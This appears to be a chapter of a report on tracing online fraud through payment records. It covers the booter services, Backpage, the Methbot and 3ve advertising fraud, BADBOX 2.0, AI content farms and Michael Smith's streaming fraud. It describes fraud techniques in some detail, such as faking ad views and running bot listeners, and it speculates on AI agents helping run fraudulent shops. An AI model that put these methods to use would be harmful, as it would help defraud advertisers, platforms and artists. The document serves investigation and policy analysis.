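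These disguises make it harder to learn who is behind a shop. An investigator who asks the acquiring bank about a counterfeit software sale gets the file on a car rental agency. The agency may know who was using its account, but the investigator then has to question another company and perhaps go through another country's courts. Closing accounts therefore partly conflicts with identifying their users. An investigator who wants a name may do better to get the bank's file before anyone complains, while the seller is still using an account it opened itself.

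### PayPal and the denial-of-service sites

A test with PayPal involved booters, a smaller and poorer kind of business. These sites sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or a home connection with traffic until it stops working. Subscriptions usually cost $10 to $300 a month. The customers are accomplices, so they have no reason to complain to a bank.

For *Stress Testing the Booters* (2015), Karami, Park and McCoy wrote software that visited booters' payment pages and recorded which PayPal accounts received the money. For about six weeks from April 2014, they only watched. Then they began reporting the accounts to PayPal, which investigated and froze those it linked to booters. The researchers followed 23 services that had been able to take PayPal payments for at least half of the period before reporting began.

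The average life of an account fell from about eight days to three. PayPal was unavailable 20 percent of the time before the reports began and 63 percent of the time afterward. Seven of the 23 services shut down. The owners of one defunct site wrote on its front page that PayPal's actions had forced them to pay for servers out of their own pockets.

Many of the others switched to Bitcoin, which their customers disliked. Lizard Stresser, a booter that took only Bitcoin, converted fewer than 2 percent of its registered users into paying subscribers, while two booters that accepted PayPal converted 15 and 23 percent. The comparison is rough because news coverage had drawn curious visitors to Lizard Stresser, but 42 of its 225 support requests came from people asking to pay by PayPal. One service kept using PayPal and went through 22 accounts, which lasted less than two days on average.

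Karami and colleagues had no comparison group of booters that they left alone. Some of the seven may have been about to close anyway, and the study does not measure whether attacks declined. The pressure also lasted only as long as somebody kept monitoring the booters, which began to send customers to PayPal through an intermediate site that hid where they had come from, or to give out payment details only on request.

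### How often a payment named somebody

*Click Trajectories*, *Priceless* and the PayPal study did not publicly identify any operators. Google (2015) still listed the disruption of payments to illegal pharmacies and counterfeit software shops among its academic partners' successes, and it was a success if judged by whether it stopped a business. The researchers had not set out to expose individuals. Karami and colleagues learned the identities of some of the booters' operators and customers but chose not to publish them. In *PharmaLeaks*, McCoy and colleagues likewise used code names for payment companies whose probable identities they knew.

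The payment records could also have helped identify the operators. PayPal told Karami and colleagues that 44 percent of the booter operators' accounts were accessed mainly from the United States, where an American subpoena could probably reach the account holder. Investigators sometimes obtained names when they asked for them.

Payment records helped identify the spammer behind Mega-D, a botnet that at one time sent about a third of the world's spam. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2010), Lance Atkinson, who had helped run an affiliate programme, pleaded guilty and told investigators about his best spammers. One of them, known as Docent, had earned nearly $467,000 in six months, which the programme paid through an online service called ePassporte. A grand jury subpoenaed the account's records, which contained his real name, Oleg Nikolaenko, and a Moscow address. The authorities arrested him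 when he came to Las Vegas for a car show. Investigators had needed an insider to point them to the account, and they could arrest Nikolaenko only because he travelled.

In another case, the trail began with a payment for hosting. According to KrebsOnSecurity (2025), investigators found that an Arizona internet company was hosting a control server for Rapper Bot, a botnet rented out for denial-of-service attacks. The company's records showed that the customer paid through PayPal, whose records led to a Gmail account and network addresses. In August 2025, federal agents arrested a 22-year-old man in Oregon. By the government's account, he admitted running the botnet and splitting the profits equally with a partner he claimed to know only as Slaykings. The trail stopped there, although the two had shared the money for months.

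Payments are often only part of the evidence. Help Net Security's *Suspected KimWolf botnet admin arrested over DDoS-for-hire operation* reports that investigators tied a suspect to another botnet through transaction records, network addresses, account information and messages. At the same time, prosecutors announced seizure warrants against services supporting 45 attack-for-hire platforms. The FBI did not need a payment to connect a man to an attack-for-hire service called Downthem. According to an affidavit published by the Justice Department, his email accounts appeared in the registration records of Cloudflare, which protected the site from attack.

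These cases suggest that people who hide carefully from their victims can be careless about hiding from the companies they pay or that pay them. The cases don't show how often such investigations succeed, because one that ends at a false name rarely makes the news.

### Sellers who get no hearing

A card network can cut off a shop's income without any court finding that the shop did anything wrong. That may not trouble anyone when the shop sells counterfeit pills, but the same pressure works on lawful businesses.

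In June 2015 Tom Dart, the sheriff of Cook County, Illinois, wrote to Visa and Mastercard about Backpage, a classified advertising site. Its adult section carried lawful advertisements as well as advertisements for prostitution, including some for trafficked children. Dart had sued another site, Craigslist, over similar material in 2009 and lost. He asked the card companies to "immediately cease and desist" from letting people use their cards to buy such advertisements, and reminded them of the laws against money laundering. Both companies stopped serving Backpage within days.

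Backpage sued, and in *Backpage v. Dart* (2015) a federal appeals court ordered the sheriff to stop. Judge Richard Posner treated the letters as threats from a public official and held that Dart could not use the card companies to suppress speech he had no power to suppress directly. Visa said it had not felt threatened, but the court was not persuaded. The order did not require the card companies to resume serving Backpage.

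In 2018 federal authorities seized Backpage, and its chief executive, Carl Ferrer, pleaded guilty to conspiracy. He admitted that after the card companies left, the site had disguised its payments as those of other businesses, much as the pharmacies had done. Much of what Dart suspected was true, but the criminal case, unlike his letters, gave the defendants a chance to answer the charges.

In July 2025 Collective Shout, an Australian campaign group, publicly urged Visa, Mastercard, PayPal and others to stop processing payments for sites that sold video games depicting rape and incest. Within days Valve, the owner of the game shop Steam, banned content that might break the rules of its payment processors and their banks and card networks, and removed hundreds of games. Itch.io, a smaller site used by independent developers, hid all its adult works from search, including many unrelated to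 the complaint, while it reviewed them. The American constitution protects speech against the government, and no official was involved in this dispute, so the developers could not use Backpage's argument.

Mastercard replied that it had not evaluated any game or required any restrictions. It said it allowed all lawful purchases and expected sellers to have controls against unlawful ones, including purchases of illegal adult content. Visa similarly said it did not make moral judgments about legal purchases. Valve answered that Mastercard had not dealt with it directly. According to Valve, its payment processors had passed on the objection and cited a Mastercard rule against transactions that might damage its brand.

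Both accounts can be true. A network writes a broad rule, a bank that would pay the fine interprets it cautiously, and a processor passes that interpretation on to the shop. The developer at the end of the chain loses sales and cannot find anyone who admits to making the decision.

The objection has less force against the complaints that McCoy and colleagues studied. Complainants had to own the brand and produce a purchase from a particular shop. These requirements let two software sellers escape by dropping a few products, but they also protect a lawful seller from someone who merely dislikes the goods. A mistaken complaint can still ruin an honest shop if a bank withholds its takings and nobody corrects the error in time. It seems reasonable to let a bank freeze an account quickly, because a fraudulent shop may be gone in two weeks, provided that the seller can see the evidence and appeal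 before losing the money for good. Asking a court for the account holder's name does less damage than freezing the account or taking the money, since the shop can keep trading in the meantime.

### When an agent runs the shop

The fake phone shop would be as exposed to these methods as a spam pharmacy, since it needs an acquiring bank whether a person or an agent answers the customers. It would also attract attention sooner. The pharmacies in Levchenko and colleagues' study shipped 49 of the 56 orders that settled, so their customers had less reason to dispute payments. Buyers whose phones never arrive will ask their banks for refunds, which can expose the shop without a researcher making a test purchase.

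An agent mostly lowers the cost of tasks that were already cheap, such as registering domains and rewriting web pages. It could also help shops screen customers. Telephoning every new customer took staff time in 2012, but an agent could make the calls for very little money and perhaps get better at spotting test buyers. Brand owners could also use agents to buy from far more shops than McCoy and colleagues could by hand.

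The agent still needs an account in somebody's name, but it may no longer have to wait long for one. In 2011 Levchenko and colleagues could not find a payment company that would set up a seller in under five days. Firms such as Stripe now let many small businesses take cards soon after signing up and do some of their checks later. An operator with a supply of borrowed identities could have the agent open a new account whenever one closed. The operation might then resemble the booter that used up 22 PayPal accounts more than the pharmacies that depended on a bank in Baku. Stopping it would take the same constant monitoring that the booter required.

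Someone also has to care enough to keep complaining. The software maker had its own sales to defend and pursued each new account for months. A buyer who has lost the price of one phone will probably stop after getting a refund. The card networks and payment companies are better placed to connect many such disputes, because they can see when different shops use the same bank details or identity documents.

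An agent may instead advertise a shop that somebody else owns, as most spammers did. The bank's file then leads to the shop's owner, who may never have met the agent's operator but has to know where to send the commission. Investigators found Nikolaenko through a payment of that kind. A shop's payout records could lead them to an agent's operator in the same way, unless the commission goes to a crypto wallet that no company has linked to a name.

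## The Methbot and 3ve advertising fraud cases

The Methbot and 3ve (pronounced "Eve") operations used automated browsers to load online advertisements nobody saw, then collected the money advertisers paid for them. Methbot ran on rented servers from 2014 to 2016. The part of 3ve that reached court ran on malware-infected computers from 2015 to 2018. In November 2018 US prosecutors charged eight men over the two schemes.

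The spam pharmacies depended on banks that would accept their customers' card payments. Methbot and 3ve instead got their money from other advertising companies, which paid by bank transfer, often against an invoice. Investigators who could get the records could therefore trace this income.

### How an advertiser's dollar reaches a website

Website owners, called publishers in the trade, commonly sell advertising space by auction. When a reader opens a page, a supply-side platform offers the space on the publisher's behalf. Demand-side platforms bid for it on behalf of advertisers, and the winner's advertisement loads with the page. Ad networks may stand between the supply-side platform and the publisher. All these intermediaries charge fees, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2018). The same space can also pass through many auctions before it is sold, according to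 a white paper by Google and the security firm White Ops, quoted in TechRadar's *The king of fraud who commanded an army of millions*.

The table follows one dollar, which might buy a hundred views of a video advertisement, through the chain. The individual fees are invented for illustration, but the publisher's half is realistic. In a 2020 study for British advertisers, the accounting firm PwC found that publishers received 51 percent of the money spent. PwC could not trace another 15 percent.

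| Who takes a share | Honest sale | Faked views |
|---|---|---|
| Demand-side platform | 15¢ | 15¢ |
| Supply-side platform | 15¢ | 15¢ |
| First ad network | 10¢ | 10¢ |
| Second ad network | 10¢ | 60¢ |
| Newspaper | 50¢ | 0¢ |

In the right-hand column, a fraudster owns the second ad network. They have agreed to place the advertisement in the newspaper, but instead load it on a blank page falsely labeled as the newspaper's, in a browser nobody is watching. They keep the 50 cents the newspaper would have received, as well as their own fee. The other three firms earn the same 40 cents either way.

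Advertising fraud is harder to notice than a phone order that never arrives, because an advertiser receives a count of views, which looks much the same whether people or machines produced them. In May 2018, an infected computer at a business in Blue Point, New York, loaded an advertisement for a nonprofit hospital in West Islip. The computer's owner saw nothing, and the hospital had no missing delivery to alert it to the fraud.

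An advertiser can sometimes find out whether its advertising works by stopping it. Kevin Frisch, who had run part of Uber's advertising, later recalled that the company cut about $100 million from a $150 million budget for attracting new app users and saw almost no change in the number of installs. Few advertisers try this, because they would lose sales if the advertising was working.

### Methbot's rented servers

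According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2020), Aleksandr Zhukov, a Russian, owned Media Methane, an ad network with offices in Russia and Bulgaria. Other networks paid it to place advertisements on publishers' sites. Zhukov instead rented more than 2,000 servers in data centres in Dallas and the Netherlands and had them load the advertisements on blank pages. He disguised these as pages belonging to more than 6,000 publishers, including the New York Times, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York's *Russian Cybercriminal Sentenced to 10 Years in Prison for Digital Advertising*.

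To make his servers' traffic look like people browsing at home, Zhukov leased more than 765,000 network addresses and registered them under the names of American internet providers. His programmers set the servers' clocks to New York time and made the software scroll, click at random and stop videos midway. One colleague warned that videos had to play for 60 to 90 seconds, because advertisers often would not pay for less. Zhukov wanted about 40 percent of the fake visitors to appear signed in to Facebook.

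On one day in October 2016, the group's control panel recorded 442 million offers of advertising space, 16 million faked views and $56,000 in revenue, or about $3.50 per thousand views. The programmers spent more than a year making the mouse movements convincing, and an AI agent could probably do much of that work now. At a third of a cent per view, an operator would profit more by having the agent write and repair the fake browser than by having it look at each page.

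White Ops exposed the scheme on 20 December 2016 and estimated that it earned $3 million to $5 million a day. Prosecutors later said that advertisers paid just over $7 million in total over more than two years. The court's loss figure of $7.6 million came from Google's calculations, so it may leave out advertisements bought through other companies. Even so, White Ops' daily estimate was more than fifty times the revenue shown on the group's own panel for that October day.

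### 3ve's infected computers

Sergey Ovsyannikov, from Kazakhstan, had bought Methbot's traffic and advised its programmers on evading detection. In December 2015 he started a similar business with Aleksandr Isaev, a Russian, and Yevgeniy Timchenko, also from Kazakhstan. Their ad network had a registered address in Edinburgh.

The 3ve group used computers infected with malware, as many as 1.7 million at once. A hidden browser on each machine fetched a fabricated page from the group's servers, offered its advertising space for sale and played the winning advertisement. The infected machines belonged to real homes and businesses, so the group didn't have to forge the registration of their network addresses, as Zhukov had. The group also checked whether security companies had flagged each machine, and Ovsyannikov told colleagues to keep flagged machines away from any supply-side platform that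 relied on the company that had flagged them.

The three men, one group within a larger operation, received more than $29 million from January 2016 to May 2017. In *The Hunt for 3ve* (2018), Google and White Ops counted more than 60,000 accounts selling advertising space across 3ve, so closing one account would have achieved little.

### What connected the accounts to people

Both groups sold their fake views through companies they owned, so an investigator who had the company's name was close to identifying its owner. Bank records also connected the owners to the machines. Ad networks paid Zhukov through a company account in the Czech Republic, which he also used to pay for servers and network addresses. He moved $5.4 million from that account to a company account in New Zealand.

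In one part of the 3ve case, prosecutors could follow a single order from request to payment. On 1 December 2016 an employee of another ad network sent Ovsyannikov a list of publishers and asked for more traffic. The next day Timchenko added ten of them to a file called "New companies for spoofing". In March 2017 that network paid more than $340,000 into the group's Czech account with the note "December revenue". The group then wired money to shell companies. Ovsyannikov controlled one of them, and another sent money on to Isaev.

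Much of the other evidence came from outside the banks.

| Kind of evidence | What investigators had | What it connected |
|---|---|---|
| Financial | Invoices, contracts and wire details for payments from Verta Media, an advertising company | Zhukov to particular income from Methbot |
| Financial | Transfers out of the Czech accounts | Income to servers, shell companies and owners |
| Servers and drives | Network addresses on Zhukov's drive | Zhukov to machines that White Ops had listed |
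| Messages and files | Task lists, emails and a spreadsheet of 3ve's servers | Named people to particular jobs |
| Cooperating firms | Traffic data from White Ops, Google and three other companies | Those machines to fake views and, in Google's data, to advertisers' payments |

In *United States v. Zhukov* (2023), the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit wrote that an FBI computer scientist found almost all the network addresses on Zhukov's drive were also on White Ops' list. The match was important because a list of addresses doesn't identify anyone by itself. The 3ve spreadsheet's sharing settings similarly tied Timchenko, who could edit it, and Isaev, who could only read it, to the servers.

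After White Ops published its findings, Methbot's operators deleted their project messages and more than 26,000 emails from the account they had used to register some 1,400 addresses. One programmer also deleted 96,000 of his own emails. Prosecutors still obtained enough messages to quote at length, and nobody in the group could have deleted the banks' records.

Payment records could show that Zhukov took the money, but he could defend himself without denying that. Bloomberg Law's *Russian ‘King of Fraud’ Defends Fake Web Traffic as Not Criminal* (2021) reports that he told the jury he had never misled anyone. The Record's *King of Fraud sentenced to 10 years in prison* reports that he said he had built artificial intelligence tools for an "absolutely legal" advertising business. On appeal, he argued that some buyers wanted automated traffic, for example to raise a site's ratings. The messages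 were therefore vital evidence of what he knew and intended. He had called himself the "king of fraud" in one, and his programmers had named a piece of their software "FakeClient".

### Arrests and recoveries

Police arrested Ovsyannikov in Malaysia in October 2018, and Zhukov in Bulgaria and Timchenko in Estonia the next month. All three were arrested outside their own countries, as the spammer Nikolaenko had been. The other five defendants were still at large when prosecutors announced the charges, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York's *Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted*. By then the FBI also had warrants to take over 31 internet domains and search 89 servers, and it disrupted the networks of infected machines together with private companies.

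A jury convicted Zhukov in May 2021. That November, the judge sentenced him to ten years in prison and ordered him to forfeit $3,827,493, less than the $4.8 million prosecutors said he had kept for himself. The appeals court upheld the conviction, the sentence and the forfeiture. The forfeiture order doesn't guarantee that the government will collect the money, which had passed through accounts in at least six countries.

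The US government recovered more of 3ve's money. Ovsyannikov and Timchenko pleaded guilty in 2019, and Switzerland later transferred $15.1 million to the United States, according to *United States Recovers Over $15 Million from Swiss Bank Accounts* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Eastern District of New York, 2022). That is about half of the $29 million the group received in its first 17 months, which is a good result for a cross-border fraud, although Isaev was still at large.

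The cases took years of work by the FBI, police in several countries and more than a dozen companies. Industry experts quoted in AdExchanger's *Conviction of Russian ad fraudster sets precedent* said that prosecution deals with only a fraction of advertising fraud. A fraudster who takes $50,000 and stops is unlikely to attract such an investigation.

### Public lists of who may sell a site's space

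In 2017 the Financial Times checked who was offering advertising space in its name. It found fake FT space on 25 exchanges, including video space on 15, although it did not sell video advertising through exchanges. It estimated that the fake space was worth about £1 million a month. Until then, buyers had no easy way to check whether a seller represented the newspaper.

The IAB Tech Lab, which writes technical standards for the advertising industry, introduced ads.txt that year. A publisher posts a plain text file called ads.txt on its website. Each line lists an exchange, the seller's account number, and whether the account belongs to the publisher ("DIRECT") or to somebody it allows to resell its ad space ("RESELLER"). If an exchange offers ad space on a newspaper's site from account 4417, the buyer's software looks for that account in the newspaper's file and can refuse to bid if it isn't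 there. Methbot's pages would have failed this check unless a publisher had listed the account selling their ad space.

The companion standard, sellers.json, followed in 2019. Each exchange publishes a file that matches its account numbers to company names and lists each company as a publisher, an intermediary or both. A related standard lets each offer of ad space carry a list of the accounts the payment will pass through. Together, these standards can give an advertiser the name of every company in the payment chain without a subpoena. But the names are only as reliable as the exchange's checks, and an exchange may mark a seller as confidential. ProPublica reported in 2022 that Google kept most of its sellers' names hidden.

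Bashir and colleagues tracked ads.txt for 15 months in *A Longitudinal Analysis of the ads.txt Standard* (2019). More than 60 percent of the popular publishers in their study had adopted it, and exchanges mostly seemed to respect it. But the researchers saw major exchanges buying space from unlisted sellers, and many files had to be cleaned of errors before a program could use them.

A correct file can also list too many resellers. Some publishers list hundreds, often at the request of companies promising more sales, and seldom review them. In 2020 the verification firm Integral Ad Science described 404bot, an operation that invented pages on real publishers' sites and sold the ad space through resellers listed in such files. The firm estimated that 404bot had affected 1.5 billion video advertisements, worth about $15 million.

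Legitimate sellers can also mislabel the advertising space they sell. For nine months until March 2022, the newspaper company Gannett misinformed buyers about which of its sites would carry their advertisements, which it called an error. Some buyers paid for space on USA Today and got space on a local paper's site. Because Gannett was an authorised seller for both sites, ads.txt could not reveal the mislabelling.

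Unrelated sites may also share one account, which Vekaria and colleagues call "dark pooling" in *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation*. They found misinformation sites using such pools to sell ad space to well-known brands. The buyer can see which account receives the money but not how its holder divides it. Someone trying to identify a site's owner can therefore publicly trace the money only as far as the shared account, because only the account holder knows whom it pays.

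Neither standard verifies that a visitor is human. A fraudster who owns a website can list their own account in the files and send automated visitors to the site, and every entry will still be accurate.

### Firms that earn from the traffic they check

Exchanges and platforms commonly take a percentage of each sale, and firms that check for fake visitors often charge by the number of advertisements they measure. All of them earn more when volume rises, whether or not people see the advertisements. A platform that filters strictly may also lose sales to a less strict one.

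Refunds can leave most of this incentive in place. In 2017 the Wall Street Journal reported that Google was compensating advertisers for fake traffic by returning its own fee, typically 7 to 10 percent of the purchase. Most of the money had already gone to other companies. Google was working with its partners on fuller refunds at the time. In the illustration above, a demand-side platform on those terms would return its 15 cents, and the advertiser would still lose the other 85. Late payment helps, because a network that pays three months after the traffic, as in the "December revenue" transfer, has time to find the fraud and withhold the money.

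It is often hard to tell whether an intermediary was careless or complicit. The employee who asked Ovsyannikov for more traffic may have known what he was buying, or may just have been trying to meet a sales target. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit did describe Verta Media as Zhukov's co-conspirator, although all eight defendants in the 2018 indictment were individuals.

Detection firms have a further conflict, because they benefit when advertisers believe that fraud is widespread and that the firms' products catch it. Judging by later evidence, White Ops greatly overestimated Methbot's income, although its list of addresses held up at trial. In March 2025 Adalytics, a small research firm, reported that for years sellers had shown large brands' advertisements to bots, including some that openly identified themselves as automated, even where companies had paid for detection.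 DoubleVerify, a detection firm whose representative had testified against Zhukov, replied that it removes such views from the bill after the advertisement loads, and it sued Adalytics for defamation. Adalytics could see advertisements load but not the final invoices, so its data cannot show how much advertisers paid for those views.

Intermediaries have reasons to fight fraud, since advertisers may leave an exchange known for fake traffic. Google and White Ops chose to cooperate, and prosecutors would have had a much weaker case against Zhukov without them. But an advertiser that suspects fraud may have to ask for records from a company that would owe it a refund if the suspicion proved correct.

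### BADBOX 2.0

In March 2025 White Ops, by then renamed HUMAN, described a newer network called BADBOX 2.0. It consisted mostly of cheap Android devices such as television boxes, many of which carried malware before their owners first switched them on. The operators rented out the devices' internet connections and used the devices for advertising fraud. In one method, a device loaded advertisements in hidden browser windows on game websites that the operators controlled. The operators were the sites' real publishers, so they did not need to impersonate a newspaper.

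Google closed the publisher accounts it connected to the network. In July 2025 it sued 25 unnamed people or companies in federal court in New York. It believed the defendants were in China and said more than 10 million devices were infected. Google presumably had payout details for the accounts it had closed. Those details may have led only to shell companies or to people who had lent their names, or Google may have had legal reasons not to name anyone yet.

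In January 2026 KrebsOnSecurity reported that the people behind a rival botnet, Kimwolf, had shared a screenshot of what appeared to be BADBOX 2.0's control panel, including the email addresses of its authorised users. Krebs used old registrations and leaked account data to trace several addresses to people and companies in China. The FBI and Google were still looking for the operators at the time. An email address on a control panel is good evidence that somebody had access, but it doesn't show who received the advertising money. Google's payout records might help to show that.

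## AI content farms and streaming fraud

The Methbot and 3ve groups collected advertisers' money through a chain of intermediaries. Many smaller operators deal with a single platform, which needs a name, tax details and a bank account to pay them for views or plays. AI has helped two such businesses grow. Content farms fill websites or social media accounts with cheaply made material to earn a share of advertising revenue or bonuses that platforms pay to creators. Streaming fraudsters upload music and use software to play it repeatedly. In both businesses, the platform has an account holder's details before anyone complains, and usually finds it harder to decide whether the views or plays deserve payment.

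### Counting content farms

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had identified 3,006 AI content farms by 17 March 2026 (Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues, *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*). Its first count, in May 2023, found 49 (NewsGuard, 2026).

NewsGuard has changed how it finds AI content farms. In 2023 its analysts looked for chatbot error messages that careless publishers had left in their articles. Now software from Pangram Labs flags sites where much of the text looks machine-written, and analysts remove those flagged by mistake, according to The Decoder's *AI spam websites flood the web with false information*. Part of the increase in NewsGuard's count therefore probably comes from better detection. The Decoder also reports that the count doubled in a year and was growing by 300 to 500 sites a month. Even 300 a month would add 3,600 in a year, more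 than the whole list contained, so either the pace had recently picked up or the new software was still finding older sites.

*He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reports a far higher count, with more than 15,000 sites in French alone. The two lists almost certainly use different thresholds, and neither measures how much the sites earn.

*How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) describes Brown Brothers Media, a large network whose owners were open about their business. The company bought legitimate news sites and ran them with AI articles, fake writers and plagiarism. The brothers said their sites got 50 million page views a month. If advertising brought in $5 per thousand views, which is only a guess, that would be $250,000 a month. *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites* (Dupré and Christian, 2026) reports that the company stopped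 publishing within two weeks, at least for the time being. Press attention led it to stop, apparently without any platform withdrawing payment.

### What platforms refuse to pay for

Most content farms sell their advertising space through the same automated auctions that Zhukov exploited. In 2023 NewsGuard found AI-written sites carrying advertisements from 141 well-known brands, which had probably never heard of the sites. Google had served more than 90 percent of the advertisements.

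Google, YouTube and Meta have since tightened their rules, though in different ways.

| Rule | What it targets | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Google Search, March 2024 | Large numbers of pages made mainly to manipulate search rankings | Lower ranking or removal from search results |
| YouTube, July 2025 | Mass-produced or repetitive videos | Loss of advertising income for the whole channel |
| Meta, July 2025 | Repeated reuse of other people's posts on Facebook | Loss of payouts for a period, and fewer viewers |

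Google's policy on "scaled content abuse" replaced a narrower one on automatically generated text, and applies whether people or machines wrote the pages. The policy covers search, so it reduces a farm's income by reducing its visitors. AdSense, the Google service that places ads on other people's websites and pays the owners, has separate rules against low-value pages. A site can drop out of search results and still earn ad income from visitors who arrive through Facebook.

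YouTube mostly changed the wording of its rule, renaming "repetitious" content "inauthentic" content. It said that such videos had been ineligible for payment for years. Creators may still use AI, so a channel that uses a synthetic voice to read an original script should keep its income. A channel that posts the same slideshow fifty times with different names in it should lose its income.

Meta's rule mainly targets copying, so an operator who generates a new picture every ten minutes may well keep the payouts. None of the three rules bans material just because a machine made it. That is sensible, since honest publishers use the same tools, but reviewers must then judge effort and purpose, which are hard to see in a finished page.

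### Output after the money stops

Google said in April 2024 that its changes had left 45 percent less low-quality, unoriginal content in search results. That figure measures what searchers see, so it leaves out pages that farms still publish but nobody finds. An outside count of about 49,000 websites found 837 missing from Google's results soon after the new policy began. Originality.ai, which sells AI detection, found signs of AI writing on all the missing sites. The sites' owners probably lost most of their visitors, but it is unknown how many gave up and how many bought another web address.

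The YouTube channels Screen Culture and KH Studio made trailers for films that did not exist, mixing real clips with AI images. YouTube stopped their advertising income in early 2025, after the trade publication Deadline reported on them. Losing this money led the channels to add labels such as "concept trailer", but they dropped the labels after YouTube restored the income. In December 2025 YouTube closed both channels, which together had more than a billion views.

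Closing channels has a more obvious effect on output. Kapwing, a video-editing company, examined 15,000 of YouTube's most popular channels in late 2025 and found 278 that showed only low-quality AI video. In January 2026 it found that YouTube had removed 16 of the 100 most popular channels of this kind, or at least their videos. Kapwing could not tell whether the owners had started again elsewhere.

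Some content farms would stay in business without platform payouts. EU DisinfoLab's *AI Disinfo Hub* reports that European fact-checkers found a wave of sexualised AI images of female fans during the 2026 football World Cup, and named platform payments as the main driver. But the accounts often also led viewers to sites such as OnlyFans, where the operator could charge them directly. If Facebook withdrew its bonus from such an account, the images would still be useful as free advertising.

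### Coming back through another account

AdSense forbids publishers whose accounts it has closed for invalid traffic from opening new ones, and YouTube has a similar rule for people whose channels it terminates. To enforce these rules, Google has to recognize a banned person who returns. Email addresses are little help because a new one is free. A bank account in somebody else's name is harder to get, so payout details are some of the better evidence that a new account belongs to a banned operator.

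Operators can avoid this check by using somebody else's account. YouTube generally requires 1,000 subscribers and 4,000 hours of viewing in a year before it shares advertising income on ordinary videos. The threshold keeps out throwaway channels but makes an approved channel worth buying or renting. In 2024 the technology site 404 Media described people in India, Vietnam and the Philippines who earned Facebook bonuses from AI images aimed at Americans. Instructors taught the method in online videos, and sellers offered pages that Facebook had already approved to receive payments.

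The platform's records for a rented page list the page's owner, much as the phone shop's bank records might list a student who had lent an account. The owner takes a cut and passes on the rest, so an investigator would have to ask the owner or the owner's bank where the money went. If the owner is abroad, a court order against the platform may produce only a name that local police have no interest in.

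AI agents probably make these substitutions more useful. Someone running twenty rented pages once had to write for all of them, but an agent can now do that for the price of model access. It can also write the messages that recruit more page owners.

### Michael Smith's bots and songs

The best-documented streaming fraud began before today's AI agents existed. Michael Smith, a musician from Cornelius, North Carolina, uploaded songs to Spotify, Apple Music, Amazon Music and YouTube Music and had automated accounts play them. According to the US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Michael Smith* (2024), he bought email addresses in bulk, mostly under invented names, and paid people in the United States and abroad to register listener accounts with them. At times he had as many as 10,000 active accounts. He ran them in browser tabs on rented cloud computers, where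 small programs played his songs continuously, and used virtual private networks to hide the accounts' common origin.

In October 2017 Smith emailed himself an estimate of his streaming income. He had 52 cloud accounts, each running 20 listeners, or 1,040 in all. Each listener could play about 636 songs a day, and he estimated half a cent per play. That came to 661,440 plays and $3,307.20 a day, or about $1.2 million a year. At that rate each listener earned $3.18 a day, so an ordinary $10 monthly subscription would pay for itself in little more than three days. Smith usually bought family plans, which cost less per person.

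A subscription can earn more than it costs because of how platforms share out their revenue. Most put a fixed percentage into a pool and divide the pool by plays. The UN's intellectual property agency, WIPO, points out that this limits the supply of money. Suppose 1,000 people each pay $10 a month, of which $7 goes into the pool, and each plays 600 songs. Then add one of Smith's accounts, which also costs $10 a month but plays 19,080 songs in 30 days. The new account adds $7 to the pool, but its plays earn about $216, so everybody else's music earns about $209 less in total.

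SoundCloud has used a different system for some independent musicians since 2021, dividing each subscriber's money only among the artists that subscriber plays. Under that rule, Smith could never get back more than the $7 he put in through his fake listener. To profit, a fraudster would have to use stolen accounts or find a platform that still pools subscribers' money.

### Why Smith needed so many songs

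Platforms look for songs with implausible numbers of plays. Smith's 661,440 daily plays would average about 6,600 per song across 100 songs, but fewer than seven across 100,000. In October 2018 he wrote to two associates, "we need a TON of content with small amounts of Streams."

Smith's own catalogue was too small, and he didn't get enough songs by using a music publicist's catalogue or selling fake plays to other musicians. In 2018 he began working with the head of an AI music company and a promoter. Under a February 2019 contract, he would receive between 1,000 and 10,000 songs a month and pay $2,000 or 15 percent of their streaming revenue, whichever was greater. The company's head told him, "This is not 'music,' it's 'instant music'." The files arrived with random letters and numbers for names. Smith gave them random titles such as "Zygotic Washstands" and credited them to artists such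 as Calm Baseball.

By June 2019 he reported 88 million total plays and income of about $110,000 a month, and he asked for another 10,000 songs. The bots produced 80.9 million plays in one month of 2023, according to WSOC-TV's *Cornelius man sentenced to prison for streaming music fraud scheme* (2026).

The indictment exaggerates how thinly the plays were spread. It states that a billion plays across tens of thousands of songs would come to a couple of plays each, when the average would be more than 10,000. Over five years, though, that is only about six plays per song per day. At that average, the songs would also have qualified for payment under a rule that Spotify introduced in 2024, under which a track earns nothing until it has had 1,000 plays in the previous 12 months. The rule limits how thinly a fraudster can spread plays, but it also denies honest beginners their first few dollars.

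### From royalties to debit cards

Smith's listeners were fake, but he collected the royalties more or less openly. The distributors that placed his music on the platforms knew him by name, and so did the Mechanical Licensing Collective (MLC), the nonprofit that collects certain songwriting royalties from American streaming services. They lacked proof that he controlled the listeners.

From about 2020 to 2023, Smith moved $1.3 million of royalties into a US bank account in the name of SMH Entertainment, then sent it to a Manhattan company that issues debit cards to businesses for their employees. He gave the company dozens of invented names, said they were his staff, and used the cards to pay for the listeners' subscriptions. A streaming platform would see many customers paying with many cards, but anyone with both the bank's and the card company's records could see that Smith was using the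 royalties to pay for the listeners who generated them. Prosecutors based a money-laundering charge on these transfers.

As in Zhukov's case, the evidence of intent came from messages, and the payments showed who benefited. Smith had written in emails about getting around "anti fraud policies", and in February 2024 he boasted of more than 4 billion plays and $12 million in royalties since 2019.

Stopping Smith still took a long time. A distributor warned him about one song in March 2018, and that October it said it would remove all his releases. A streaming platform that the indictment does not name accused him in March 2019. He denied everything each time, and by 2023 he was using yet another distributor, which he promised in writing that he would not fake any plays. Either the companies did not share their suspicions or the later ones did not act on them. In 2023 several distributors and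 platforms formed the Music Fights Fraud Alliance, partly to exchange such information.

Prosecutors charged Smith in September 2024 with fraudulently obtaining more than $10 million. In March 2026 he pleaded guilty to one count of conspiracy to commit wire fraud, which has a maximum sentence of five years (Music Business Worldwide, *Streaming fraud man who pocketed $8m*). He agreed to forfeit $8,091,843.64 (Curcio, 2026, *North Carolina Man Pleads Guilty in $8 Million AI Streaming Fraud Case*). The forfeiture figure is probably a safer estimate of his gains than the $10 million first alleged or the $12 million he boasted of, because both Smith and the prosecutors accepted it.

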